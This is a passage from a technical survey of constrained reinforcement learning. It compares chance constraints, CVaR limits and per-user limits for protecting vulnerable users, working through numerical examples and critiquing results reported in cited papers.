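where G is 1 if every step was safe and 0 otherwise. The agent can estimate this from its own episodes without knowing the transition probabilities. However, any episode with even one unsafe step contributes zero, so an agent that is nearly always unsafe at first gets almost no information about how to improve. Their second version replaces G with the product of two terms: whether the episode has been safe so far, and an estimate of the probability that it will stay safe. An episode that goes wrong at step 80 then still provides information about the first 79 steps.

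They tested both versions on a simulated lunar lander whose speed had to stay below a limit throughout the descent, with a target of 95% safe episodes. Averaged over ten training runs, the agent was safe in 84.3% of episodes without a constraint, 89.0% with the per-step limit, 93.3% with the first whole-episode method and 95.3% with the second. These results are encouraging, but a per-step limit strict enough in theory to guarantee 95% would have done so if the agent had met it. The per-step agent must therefore have fallen short because its limit was looser or its training was imperfect, not because it used a per-step limit.

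A newer robotics paper suggests that the sparse signal is still a problem. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends its theory to whole-episode constraints but reports that training on one "tends to stall learning". The experiments on a humanoid robot and a drone therefore use a per-step cost, smoothed so that it rises as the robot approaches the edge of the safe set. In a simulated squatting task, this method was safer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

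They also discount the cost, which worked better in practice but weakens the guarantee. For an episode of 500 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, their formula implies that meeting the constraint only keeps the probability of a violation below about 30δ, which is no restriction once δ is above 3.4%. Designers who rely on a per-step limit for long courses of treatment should therefore leave the cost undiscounted or tighten the limit accordingly.

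### Bellman distributional certificates

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, return to the remaining budget and ask how much data an agent needs to learn a policy that provably meets a chance constraint. They compute violation probabilities backwards from the end of the episode, which avoids testing each candidate policy separately. Such testing would be infeasible because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

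Let q(s, b, h) be the probability that the budget runs out by the end, given state s, remaining budget b and step h. If the policy takes action a, which uses up an amount w(s, a) of the budget, then

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − w(s, a), h + 1), summing over next states s′.

At the final step, q is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 if it hasn't. The initial budget is rounded down and every charge is rounded up, so rounding errors can only make a policy look more dangerous than it is.

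The agent doesn't know P, so for each state and action it draws the same number of samples and builds a set of transition probabilities consistent with them. At each step of the recursion, it uses the transition probabilities in the set that give the highest violation probability. The result is the certificate, an upper bound on the policy's true violation probability. The same sets apply to every time step, budget level and policy, including one the agent picks after looking at the data.

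Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, ε the permitted shortfall in return, and m a safety margin. (The agent's return is compared with that of the best policy whose violation probability is at most δ − m, after rounding.) Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is

S · A · [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)m²)].

The first term is the usual amount of data for learning a good policy without any constraint. The second is the data needed to certify safety close to the limit, and it quadruples whenever the margin halves. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the return can't exceed 100. A shortfall of 0.5 and a margin of half a percentage point then contribute 4 million each, before constants. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with S² and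 with 1/(1 − γ)⁴.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Each action may lead to only a small, fixed number of next states, which is unrealistic for a patient described by dozens of continuous measurements. The agent needs the same kind of simulator as the method of Bai and colleagues. The theorem also assumes access to a planning oracle, a procedure that finds the best policy among those that pass the certificate.

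### The cost in data and the cost in computation

Most of the computational difficulty lies in the planning problem that the oracle is assumed to solve. Lu and Yi prove that finding the best deterministic policy under a chance constraint is NP-hard even when the agent knows the transitions and nothing is random, so there is probably no fast general method. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The agent sees the items one at a time and takes or skips each, with value as the reward and weight as the cost.

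Since nothing in this construction is random, an average limit would be as hard as a chance constraint for deterministic policies. Letting the agent randomise makes the problem easy under an average limit, because the agent can take an item half the time and use up only half its weight. With a chance constraint, the best randomised policy takes the best set of items within the weight limit in a share 1 − δ of episodes and every item in the rest, so finding it still requires solving the knapsack problem.

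Earlier work found that even checking the constraint can be hard. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) studies whether the probability of meeting a cost requirement exceeds a given level. This problem is PP-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP, even when there are no decisions to make and no state ever recurs. With decisions it is PSPACE-complete, and when states can also recur it is EXP-complete, so the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) studies whether a policy with no memory or randomness can reach a target with the highest possible probability while keeping its discounted cost below a threshold, which is NP-complete to decide.

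These are worst-case results, and they matter less when a coarse budget is good enough. With a few hundred budget levels and a modest number of states, the linear program is still of manageable size. Kim and Jang avoid the planning problem by choosing from a short list of complete strategies. They estimate the whole cost distribution of each strategy and pick the best one that exceeds the budget rarely enough. By their bound, estimating the violation rates of 50 strategies to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 independent cost samples per strategy. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of strategies, but the chosen strategy can be no better than the best one on the list.

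A limit on the average cost can also enforce a chance constraint, without the hard planning problem. By Markov's inequality, if costs can't be negative and the mean cost is at most δt, the cost exceeds t with probability at most δ. Lu and Yi compared this shortcut with their own method on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the cost was transmission line overloads and δ was 15%. With 5,000 samples per state and action, their method found the best deterministic policy in all 60 trials. Even with perfect knowledge of the grid, the shortcut's return was about 0.2% lower.

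The loss in expected return can be far larger when ordinary treatment has some cost for everyone. In the example of robust and vulnerable users, if serious harm means any cost above 10 and δ is 1%, the shortcut requires a mean cost of at most 0.1, which limits expected return to 6.4. Limiting the probability of serious harm directly allows an expected return of 9.84.

### What the limit permits for vulnerable users

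That return of 9.84 is a weaker argument for the chance constraint than it looks, because it doesn't show how the agent uses the 1% chance of serious harm it is allowed. Assume again that the agent can see each user's type. It always gives robust users intensive mode, because that mode never causes them serious harm. Intensive mode always causes vulnerable users serious harm, so the limit applies only to how often they get it.

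| Limit on serious harm | Chance that a vulnerable user is seriously harmed | Expected cost to a vulnerable user | Expected return over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all episodes | 100% | 20 | 10 |
| 1% of all episodes | 20% | 4 | 9.84 |
| 0.1% of all episodes | 2% | 0.4 | 9.804 |
| 1% of vulnerable users' episodes | 1% | 0.2 | 9.802 |

At δ = 5%, the agent can harm every vulnerable user and still meet the limit exactly. At δ = 1%, each vulnerable user still has a 20% chance of serious harm, while robust users have none. An operator could truthfully advertise that 99% of episodes are free of serious harm, but this would badly mislead the people most at risk. The main objection to the chance constraint as protection for individuals is that it limits the share of all episodes that end in serious harm, not each user's own risk.

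The constraint also doesn't depend on how far a cost exceeds the threshold. If intensive mode gave each vulnerable user a cost of 200 instead of 20, every return and probability in the table would stay the same. The average limit of 2, however, would rule out giving everyone intensive mode, because the mean cost would rise to 10.95.

A limit on the probability of serious harm can lead the agent to harm the people who would suffer most. Suppose intensive mode would impose a cost of 12 on half of the vulnerable users and 200 on the other half, and that the second half would gain slightly more from it, 4.1 instead of 4. With δ = 2.5%, the best policy gives intensive mode to everyone in the second half and nobody in the first. Each violation counts equally against the limit, so the agent chooses the users who bring the most reward. A limit on average cost would protect the second half first.

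The same problem occurs within an episode. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain observe that once an episode has become unsafe, later actions cannot change whether it counts as safe. A patient who has crossed the threshold gets no further protection from the constraint, although this may be when they most need it. A low threshold can also favour policies that concentrate harm on fewer people. If any cost above zero counts as serious in the coin-tossing example, the policy that harms half of its users twice has a violation rate of 50%, while the one that spreads the same harm more widely has a rate of 75%.

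### Smaller limits, more thresholds and separate groups

Defenders of the chance constraint can reply that these problems come from a badly chosen limit. The easiest correction is a smaller δ. In the example, lowering δ from 1% to 0.1% cuts each vulnerable user's risk from 20% to 2% and barely reduces return. But the operator has to know how rare vulnerable users are to choose the right value, as with a tighter average limit.

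A smaller δ is also harder to verify. Lu and Yi propose a second training method, which needs no model of the environment and tests the finished policy on new episodes before accepting it. With 95% confidence and a margin of half a percentage point, their test takes about 295,000 episodes. A margin of 0.05 points, more suitable for δ = 0.1%, would take 100 times as many. A statistical test designed for rare events needs far fewer if the policy is very safe. About 3,000 episodes without serious harm would support a limit of 0.1% at the same confidence. But if the test can't be run in a realistic simulator, each episode exposes a real person to a policy that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

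Using several thresholds partly solves the severity problem. Lu and Yi allow any number of chance constraints, each with its own cost, threshold and δ. In the example with costs of 12 and 200, the operator could add a rule that at most 0.1% of episodes may cost more than 100. The agent could then give intensive mode to only 4% of the most severely affected users, and would use the rest of its 2.5% allowance on those who suffer a cost of 12. But the constraints still don't limit how far a cost can exceed the highest threshold, which is one reason to limit the mean cost of the worst cases (CVaR) instead.

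The best reply to the objection about who bears the risk is a separate chance constraint for each group. The last row of the table shows the result of limiting serious harm to 1% of vulnerable users' episodes. Compared with a 1% limit on all episodes, this cuts their risk from 20% to 1% and lowers the expected return by only 0.038. It also fits the standard form, because the designer can define a cost that counts only harm to vulnerable users and, since they make up 5% of the population, permit such serious harm in 0.05% of all episodes. This answers the objection if the agent can recognise vulnerable users and everyone within the group faces a similar risk. But it gives up the single society-wide failure rate that made the chance constraint attractive, and it comes close to a separate limit for every user.

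## The case for limiting the average harm of the worst cases

A limit on the probability of serious harm does not depend on how far each cost exceeds the threshold. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, because it averages the costs of the worst cases. With a tail size α of 10% and a budget of 2, for example, the worst 10% of episodes must have a mean cost of at most 2. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published practical methods for optimising CVaR in 2000, mainly for financial losses, and many researchers in constrained reinforcement learning have since adopted CVaR.

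### Computing CVaR

Suppose ten equally likely episodes have costs of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 8 and 12. Their mean is 3. If α is 20%, the tail consists of the two worst episodes, and CVaR is the mean of 8 and 12, which is 10. If α is 25%, the tail consists of two and a half episodes, so the episode with a cost of 3 gets half weight, and CVaR is (12 + 8 + 1.5)/2.5 = 8.6.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the same answers without sorting the costs:

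CVaRα(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[(C − ν)⁺]/α },

where (C − ν)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds ν, or zero if it doesn't. For the ten episodes and α = 20%, a few values of ν give:

| ν | Mean excess above ν | ν + (mean excess)/0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 15 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 11 |

Any ν from 3 to 8 gives the minimum, because each separates the two worst episodes from the rest. The best ν is therefore the edge of the tail, called the value at risk.

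The formula is useful for training because, once ν is fixed, it contains only an ordinary expected value. A policy meets the CVaR limit if E[(C − ν)⁺] is at most α(d − ν) for at least one ν. For a fixed ν, the remaining-budget device from the previous section works again, but the agent starts with a budget of ν and incurs a final charge equal to the amount by which it exceeds that budget, instead of a flat charge of 1. ν is hard to choose because the best ν and the best policy depend on each other.

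### What CVaR offers that a bare probability does not

In 1999, Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions for a sensible measure of risk and called measures that meet them coherent. A cost that is at least as high in every outcome must count as at least as risky. Adding a fixed cost must add exactly that amount to the risk, and doubling the cost in every outcome must double the risk. The risk of two costs added together must never exceed the sum of their separate risks. CVaR meets all four conditions, but value at risk, which a chance constraint limits, fails the last one.

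For example, suppose a treatment has two independent side effects, and each has a cost of 10 in 4% of episodes. Each side effect alone passes a rule that at most 5% of episodes may have any cost, but together they affect 7.8% of episodes and fail it. With α = 5%, each side effect has a CVaR of 8, and their combined cost has a CVaR of 10.3, which is below the sum of 16. A designer can therefore limit the CVaR of each harm separately and use the sum of those limits as a valid, if cautious, limit on the CVaR of the total cost.

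The limit CVaRα(C) ≤ d also implies the chance constraint P(C > d) < α. Otherwise, every episode in the worst share α would have a cost above d, and so their mean would exceed d. When costs can't be negative, the probability of a cost above any higher threshold t is at most αd/t. With α = 10% and d = 2, for example, at most 1% of episodes can have a cost above 20.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, give a sharper bound for particular shapes of tail. If the excess above the edge of the tail follows an exponential distribution, only 37% of the tail lies above its own mean, so P(C > d) is at most 0.37α. (Their printed formula multiplies by 1 − α, apparently through a mix-up between the two conventions for α.)

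For an agent that serves many people, the most valuable property of a CVaR limit is that it caps the expected cost for groups even if the operator doesn't know which group needs protection. A group that makes up at least a share α of episodes can't have a higher mean cost than the worst α of episodes, so a CVaR limit of d caps its expected cost at d. For a smaller group with share w, the cap is αd/w if costs can't be negative, compared with d/w under an average limit. These caps don't establish whether the worst episodes fall on the most vulnerable people.

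### The two kinds of user under a CVaR limit

In the example with 95% robust and 5% vulnerable users, giving everyone intensive mode has a mean cost of 1.95. The worst 10% of episodes consist of all the vulnerable users, at a cost of 20 each, and an equal number of robust users, at a cost of 1 each. Their average cost, the CVaR, is therefore 10.5, so a CVaR limit of 2 rules this policy out.

Assume again that the agent can see each user's type, and let x be the share of all episodes in which a vulnerable user gets intensive mode. If every robust user gets it too, CVaR is

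[20x + (0.1 − x)]/0.1 = 1 + 190x.

A limit of 2 allows x to be 1/190, so each vulnerable user gets intensive mode with a probability of 10.5%. The expected cost to a vulnerable user is 2.1 and the expected return is 9.82. The result depends on the size of the tail:

| Tail size α | CVaR if everyone gets intensive mode | Vulnerable users given intensive mode under a limit of 2 | Expected cost to a vulnerable user | Expected return over all users |
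|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 5.3% | 1.05 | 9.81 |
| 10% | 10.5 | 10.5% | 2.1 | 9.82 |
| 20% | 5.75 | 21% | 4.2 | 9.84 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 53% | 10.5 | 9.91 |

These are good results for a limit that isn't defined in terms of vulnerable users. If α is no larger than their share of the population, the operator can set the budget to the highest expected cost that any such group should bear. But the operator still needs to know roughly how small the smallest group is. If only 1% of users were vulnerable and α stayed at 10%, the agent could give intensive mode to 53% of them, each with an expected cost of 10.5.

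Unlike the chance constraint, CVaR takes into account how severe the harm is. If intensive mode cost each vulnerable user 200 instead of 20, the same limit would reduce their chance of getting it from 10.5% to 1%, and their expected cost would still be about 2. In the earlier variation with costs of 12 and 200, a chance constraint led the agent to give intensive mode to the users it harmed most. Under a CVaR limit of 2, the agent gives intensive mode to none of those users and to 36% of the users for whom the cost is 12.

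CVaR limits can greatly reduce return when they are set below a cost that almost everyone incurs. Once 10% of episodes are intensive, every episode in the tail has a cost of at least 1. A CVaR limit of 0.9 therefore allows intensive mode in only 9% of episodes, which lowers the expected return to 6.36, even though intensive mode does robust users little harm. A limit of 0.9 on average cost would allow intensive mode in 90% of episodes, for an expected return of 9.6. An operator should probably use CVaR to rule out severe harm, not to reduce common minor harm.

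### Learning the edge of the tail with the policy

Chow and colleagues extend the ordinary primal-dual loop by learning ν at the same time as the policy and the multiplier λ. In terms of reward, one round goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, and record each episode's return R and cost C.
2. Raise ν if more than a share α of the episodes cost at least ν, and lower it if fewer do.
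3. Improve the policy, counting each episode as worth R − (λ/α)(C − ν)⁺.
4. Raise λ if ν plus the mean excess divided by α is above the budget d. Otherwise lower it, though never below zero.

In the list of ten episodes, with α = 20% and ν = 5, the eight episodes with the lowest costs get no penalty. The episode with a cost of 8 gets a penalty of 15λ, and the one with a cost of 12 gets 35λ. The step sizes make ν change fastest and λ slowest, so each quantity has time to settle before the slower ones move much.

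Chow and his co-authors prove that this process converges, but only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. The earlier proof of a zero duality gap doesn't apply here because it relied on tossing a coin between two policies to get a cost halfway between theirs. If one policy always has a cost of 0 and another always has a cost of 10, a coin toss between them has a mean cost of 5. Its CVaR at α = 10% is still 10, because the worst tenth of episodes all come from the second policy. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that nobody has shown how the Lagrangian problem in this approach relates to the original constrained problem.

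Chow and colleagues first tested their methods on a simulated purchase. The price starts at 1 and either doubles (with probability 65%) or halves at each of up to 20 steps, and the buyer either buys or pays 0.1 to wait. For the CVaR-constrained agent, the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes was limited to 3. One of the two training methods, actor-critic, updates the policy at every step. With this method, the agent trained without a limit had a mean cost of 1.11, and its worst 5% of episodes averaged 3.33. The chance-constrained agent met its own limit, with a 95th percentile of 2.3, but its worst 5% averaged 4.01. The CVaR-constrained agent's worst 5% averaged 2.21, and its mean cost was 1.34, compared with 1.82 for the chance-constrained agent.

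Here the chance constraint clearly made rare outcomes worse, which supports the main argument for CVaR. This didn't happen with the paper's other method, which updates the policy from whole episodes. The chance and CVaR versions of that method had nearly the same mean cost (1.99 and 2.00) and tail cost (2.06 and 2.00). Both CVaR methods were more cautious than the limit of 3 required, which the paper attributes to local optima.

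The paper's second experiment is closer to the problem of serving people. In a simulator trained on data from a large company's website, a policy chooses among four kinds of advertisement for each visitor, over 15 steps. The constraint requires the 5% of visitors with the fewest clicks to average at least 0.12 discounted clicks, so it sets a minimum on benefit instead of a limit on harm. The paper reports that the constraint raised this average from 0.037 to 0.126 with one method, while mean clicks fell by 28%. With the other method, the average rose from 0 to 0.137 and mean clicks fell by 56%.

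These numbers are hard to accept as described. Any visitor who clicks has a discounted total of at least 0.75, so a mean of 0.29 implies that more than 60% of visitors never clicked. The lowest 5% should therefore average exactly zero. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the constraint reduced the average than that it helped the visitors who benefited least.

### Searching over the edge of the tail

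The coin-toss problem disappears if ν stays fixed, since the formula then contains only an expected value. In *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (NeurIPS 2024), Kim, Cho and colleagues therefore separate choosing ν from training the policy. An inner procedure trains a policy for each candidate ν, with the accumulated cost as part of the state. An outer procedure keeps a probability distribution over the candidates and shifts it towards those whose policies earn the most reward, minus a penalty for breaking the limit. They prove that this finds the best policy overall, and to their knowledge it is the first method for risk constraints with this guarantee. The proof requires the Slater condition and finite numbers of states (including levels of accumulated cost), actions and candidates.

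The method also handles spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of all costs with weights that never decrease from the mildest case to the worst. CVaR is the special case that gives equal weight to episodes in the tail and none to the rest, so it treats two tail episodes that cost 10 each the same as two that cost 1 and 19. Other spectral measures can give the 19 more weight. Training then requires a threshold for each step in the weights instead of the single threshold ν.

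Kim and his co-authors compared CVaR with two measures that weight the extremes more heavily, on a task in which a simulated robot moves to a goal past obstacles. They chose settings with similar average costs and ran each trained policy for 500 episodes. The gap between the median cost and the 99th percentile was widest with CVaR. If the very worst outcomes are the main concern, this is a reason to prefer a measure that gives them more weight, or to apply CVaR to a smaller tail.

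In their main experiments, they limited the mean cost of the worst 25% of episodes on four navigation tasks and on two walking robots with three constraints each. They trained each method five times. Their method earned the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limits on every task. To make the comparison fair, they removed the accumulated cost from the policy's inputs, so the experiments don't test the version covered by the proof.

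### Predicting the tail from each state

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), by Qisong Yang and colleagues, builds on soft actor-critic, a standard method that trains a policy alongside a critic. The critic is a neural network that predicts future totals from a given state and action. WCSAC's cost critic predicts the whole distribution of future cost as a set of quantiles. Averaging the highest quantiles gives the CVaR of future cost without a search for ν, and the agent subtracts λ times this CVaR from its predicted reward. The cost critic learns from every step, including those in low-cost episodes, so it makes better use of data than a method that learns only from whole episodes in the tail.

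However, WCSAC's constraint uses the average cost of the worst futures from each state, which training then averages over states. Kim and colleagues point out that the result is lower than the CVaR of whole episodes. In their navigation tasks, a version of WCSAC earned the highest rewards but exceeded the cost limits, and they suggest this underestimate is why.

The difference is especially large in the two-user example. If the critic's input includes each user's type, the critic correctly predicts that intensive mode always has a cost of 1 for a robust user and 20 for a vulnerable user. Because the cost for each type is certain, its CVaR equals its mean. Averaging the CVaRs over users gives 1.95, the same as the mean cost, so the tail limit protects vulnerable users no better than an average limit here. If the input did not include the type, the critic would predict a CVaR of 10.5 for everyone,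 and the same policy would fail the tail limit.

A tail constraint on future harm also ignores harm a person has already suffered, unless the designer adds it to the state. Without that addition, the constraint treats two patients with the same prospects as equally safe, even if one had a bad first session and the other had a good one.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of WCSAC, which is that it can be too cautious to discover good policies. In the paper's maze, the short path to the goal costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the agent can't tell in advance whether there is one. The long path always costs 4, and the limit is 5. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path has a mean cost of 4.7, so it meets a limit on average cost. The worst 5% of episodes on this path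 cost 20 each, so a tail limit rules it out.

McCarthy and his co-authors trained each method ten times. The agent with an average limit took the short path every time. WCSAC found the long path in only 60% of runs, and in 30% when they reduced the guard's probability to 10%. In the other runs, it took neither path. Their method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), found the long path in 100% of runs, and in 80% at the lower probability. ORAC trains several cost critics and, during exploration, favours actions whose cost might be low, given how much the critics disagree. The trained policy doesn't use this optimism, but the agent takes more risks while it learns. They acknowledge that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration, which would be a serious problem if the agent learned from real patients.

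On standard benchmarks the gains were smaller. In a navigation task with a limit of 10 on the worst half of episodes, WCSAC's worst half averaged 8.7 and ORAC's 8.9, with rewards of 33.8 and 34.2. The agent with an average limit earned 35.1, but its mean cost was 15.5, so it broke its own limit and isn't a fair measure of what a tail limit costs. In a harder task with moving obstacles, both methods narrowly missed a limit on the worst quarter of episodes. (For these tasks, McCarthy and colleagues had modified WCSAC to estimate risk in the way that Kim and colleagues proposed.)

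Another test used a simulated building with random power cuts, where cost measured how far the temperature strayed over a month. The average cost of the worst 5% of episodes was limited to 720. It reached 861 for an agent that limited only the average cost of all episodes, compared with 700 for WCSAC and 703 for ORAC. But reward, which fell as the building's demand on the grid rose, was −606 for the first agent, −1,418 for WCSAC and −1,299 for ORAC. The proportion of time outside the comfort range during power cuts fell only from 0.73 to 0.70 for WCSAC and 0.65 for ORAC. WCSAC seems to have met the tail limit mostly by making ordinary hours more comfortable rather than by preparing for power cuts.

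Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic, the method of Keswani and colleagues, combines two kinds of tail. The policy still avoids actions with a high CVaR of future cost, but λ responds to the CVaR of recent whole episodes. Their concern is that a critic may underestimate the tail early in training, in which case WCSAC's penalty would stay too low. The change would also help in the two-user example. The recent episodes would show a CVaR of 10.5, so λ would rise until the agent stopped giving intensive mode to vulnerable users. (The word "Langevin" refers to random noise that they add when training the reward critics.)

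Safe Langevin was one of six methods tested on ten simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25, five training runs per task and 30 test episodes. It had the lowest cost in seven tasks and an average below 25 in all ten. The results give mean cost, not CVaR, so they don't show whether the method did what it was designed to do. Results also varied widely between runs in some tasks. In one, the cost was 12.5 with a standard error of 23.4. In a driving simulator with a limit of 0.1, which allows almost no collisions, none of the methods met the limit.

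### Tails over single steps

Lee and colleagues take the tail over visits to state-action pairs, pooled across all steps and episodes. Their CVaR is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of these visits, with later visits discounted. This makes computation much easier because, for a fixed threshold t, each step has an adjusted cost that depends only on that step. The agent therefore needs no running total, and any ordinary learning method can train the policy. The duality gap for each t is zero under the Slater condition. Lee and colleagues prove that their Lagrangian problem, which also searches over t, is exact if the condition holds throughout a range around the best t, but in practice this range isn't known in advance.

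The method covers a family of risk measures called optimized certainty equivalents, which replace the excess (C − ν)⁺ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with other functions.

This CVaR depends only on visit counts, so it is the same for both coin-tossing policies from the previous section, with a mean cost of 1 over the worst half of visits. But the mean cost over the worst half of episodes is 2 for the policy that tosses once and 1.5 for the one that tosses at every step. A limit on single visits suits harms that matter moment by moment, such as excessive speed or too large a dose, but is a poor fit for harm that builds up in one person, such as from a lifetime dose.

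Their experiments applied the method to PPO in four navigation tasks, with small random disturbances added to every action. The constrained agent had no violations in its last ten test episodes on any task, whereas unconstrained PPO had average costs between 38 and 207. Its reward was 89% lower than unconstrained PPO's in one task and 35% and 38% lower in two others, but higher in the fourth. Because the comparison was with an unconstrained agent, it doesn't show how much of the lost reward came from limiting the tail instead of the mean.

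### Changing the standard partway through

CVaR over whole episodes is not time-consistent, which means a plan that meets the limit at the start can exceed it later. Suppose α is 10%, so that CVaR is the average harm in the worst 10% of episodes, and the limit is 5. In 5% of episodes, a medical test gives an unusual result, and the best treatment then always causes a harm of 9. All other episodes cause no harm. At the start, CVaR is 0.05 × 9/0.1 = 4.5, so the plan meets the limit. After the unusual result, the CVaR of the same treatment is 9, which is above the limit.

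Critics see this as incoherent, but the average limit has the same problem, as the earlier example with left and right starting states showed. Defenders can reply that the limit applies to the whole plan, which is chosen before anyone knows how an episode will turn out. Such a plan isn't difficult to follow either. Chow and colleagues note that Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott had already shown that the agent needs to know only the time, the current state and the accumulated cost.

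The alternative is nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at every step and so stays consistent over time, but it can be extremely cautious. Suppose a cost of 10 occurs only after two independent misfortunes in a row, each with a probability of 10%. The overall probability is 1%, so the CVaR of whole episodes at α = 10% is 1. Nested CVaR is 10, because it averages over only the worst tenth of outcomes at each step. A nested limit of 5 is also hard to explain to a clinic or regulator.

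Dynamic programming solves a problem backwards from its last step. To apply it to CVaR, several papers tracked the size of the remaining tail as part of the state, dividing α among the possible next states at each step. Jia Lin Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that this decomposition can give the wrong policy, however finely the algorithm divides the tail. It is valid for evaluating a fixed policy, but the proofs that it finds the best policy had assumed that swapping the order of two optimisation steps doesn't change the result, which isn't always true. This is a serious problem for algorithms that rely on the decomposition, but it doesn't affect Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula or methods that track accumulated cost, such as those of Chow and Kim.

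### Few episodes in the tail

The most practical objection is that the agent learns about the tail from very little data. The worst 5% of a batch of 100 episodes is only five episodes. At the best policy for the two-user example, with α = 10% and a limit of 2, only one episode in 190 is an intensive episode with a vulnerable user. About 59% of batches of 100 contain no such episode and give a measured CVaR of 1. Another 31% contain exactly one and give a measured CVaR of 2.9. So λ changes in response to estimates well below or well above the limit, and almost never in response to the true CVaR. Chow and colleagues set the number of sample episodes to 500,000 for the simulated purchase and a million for the advertising task, which is only possible in a simulator.

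Keswani and colleagues show that if a distributional critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of e, its estimate of CVaR is wrong by at most e/√α, where α is the fraction of cases in the tail. This limit is about 3.2 times the quantile error for a 10% tail and 10 times for a 1% tail. They argue that an imprecise CVaR limit is still better than none. For a 10% tail and an error of 0.5, an estimated CVaR of 2 guarantees that the true value is at most about 3.6, whereas an estimated mean of 2 with the same error guarantees only that the worst 10% average at most 25.

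Another option is importance sampling, which Chow and colleagues suggest for future work. The simulator generates rare, high-cost episodes more often, and the estimate is then corrected for their increased frequency. This requires knowing roughly what causes them. The operator could also choose a larger tail to get more data, but the limit would then give small groups a weaker guarantee. In the two-user example, moving from the worst 5% to the worst 20% quadruples both the number of tail episodes and the expected cost to each vulnerable user.

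## The case for a separate limit for every user

A CVaR limit protects a small group only if the operator has a rough idea of how small the group is. A per-user limit applies the budget to each person separately, so the operator doesn't have to estimate this. Its advocates hold that one person's safety can't make up for another person's harm. John Rawls made a similar objection to utilitarianism in 1971, arguing that adding up gains and losses across a population ignores that they belong to different people. Someone may sensibly accept a painful week in exchange for a healthy year, because the same person gets both. But a vulnerable user who suffers a cost of 20 gains nothing from the low costs of robust users.

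Designers can apply this principle by limiting each user's expected cost, by limiting the actual cost in each episode, or by requiring that no user end up worse off than under some baseline treatment. These rules differ in how they treat bad luck and harm that the agent can't prevent.

### A separate price for each type

Suppose the agent can see each user's type. The designer can then give every type its own multiplier, λᵤ:

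L(π, λ) = E[R] − Σ ρ(u) · λᵤ · (Eᵤ[C] − d), summing over all types u.

The primal-dual loop barely changes. In an episode with a user of type u, the agent trains on the reward r − λᵤc, and the update to λᵤ depends only on the mean cost to that type. Defining a separate cost for each type, with a budget of ρ(u) · d, turns the problem into an ordinary CMDP with several constraints, so the existing theory still applies. The duality gap is zero if some policy keeps every type's cost strictly below its budget.

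In the example with a budget of 2, the multiplier is zero for robust users, because their cost in intensive mode is only 1. For vulnerable users it is 0.2. Each vulnerable user gets intensive mode with 10% probability, for an expected cost of 2. The expected return over all users is 9.82, compared with 10 under an average limit of 2.

With a separate limit for every user, the mix of users no longer matters, because the problem splits into a separate problem for each type of user. The best treatment for a vulnerable user is the same whether 5% or 50% of users are vulnerable, and adding robust users can't bring a harmful policy back within the limit.

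However, the agent no longer gives everyone's harm equal weight, and equal weighting was the main ethical argument for the average limit. Under a per-user limit of 0.5, robust users get intensive mode half the time, with a multiplier of 4 on their harm, and vulnerable users get it 2.5% of the time, with a multiplier of 0.2. Everyone has an expected cost of 0.5, and the expected return is 7.905. An average limit of 0.5 gives a return of 8 with the same total harm, none of it to vulnerable users. The per-user limit does worse because it allows harm to vulnerable users for very little benefit while withholding intensive mode from robust users, for whom it is much more worthwhile.

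Defenders can reply that a cap on each person's harm is compatible with other limits. In this case, adding an average limit of 0.475 would remove all the harm to vulnerable users and lower the return by only 0.005.

### Violations that can't cancel out

An agent that serves a few types of user can keep a running multiplier for each type. With thousands of distinguishable users, most of these multipliers would rarely change, so the agent needs a way to compute the right multiplier for a user it has not seen before. Pandit and colleagues propose a method for problems with a single decision per episode.

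They first change how violations are counted over time. Primal-dual methods control a signed total, in which a round below the budget cancels a round above it. If a policy's expected cost alternates between 1 above the budget and 1 below it for 1,000 rounds, the signed total never exceeds 1, but the one-sided total, which adds up only the excesses, reaches 500.

Their algorithm builds on SquareCB, which Dylan Foster and Alexander Rakhlin introduced in 2020. One round goes as follows:

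1. Two regression models predict the loss (the opposite of reward) and the cost of each of the K actions for the current user.
2. Each action's score is its predicted loss plus a weight μ times its predicted cost.
3. The agent usually takes the action with the lowest score. It takes any other action with probability 1/(K + γ × gap), where the gap is how much worse that action scores and γ controls how much the agent explores.
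4. The agent observes the loss and cost of the action it took, and both models learn from them.

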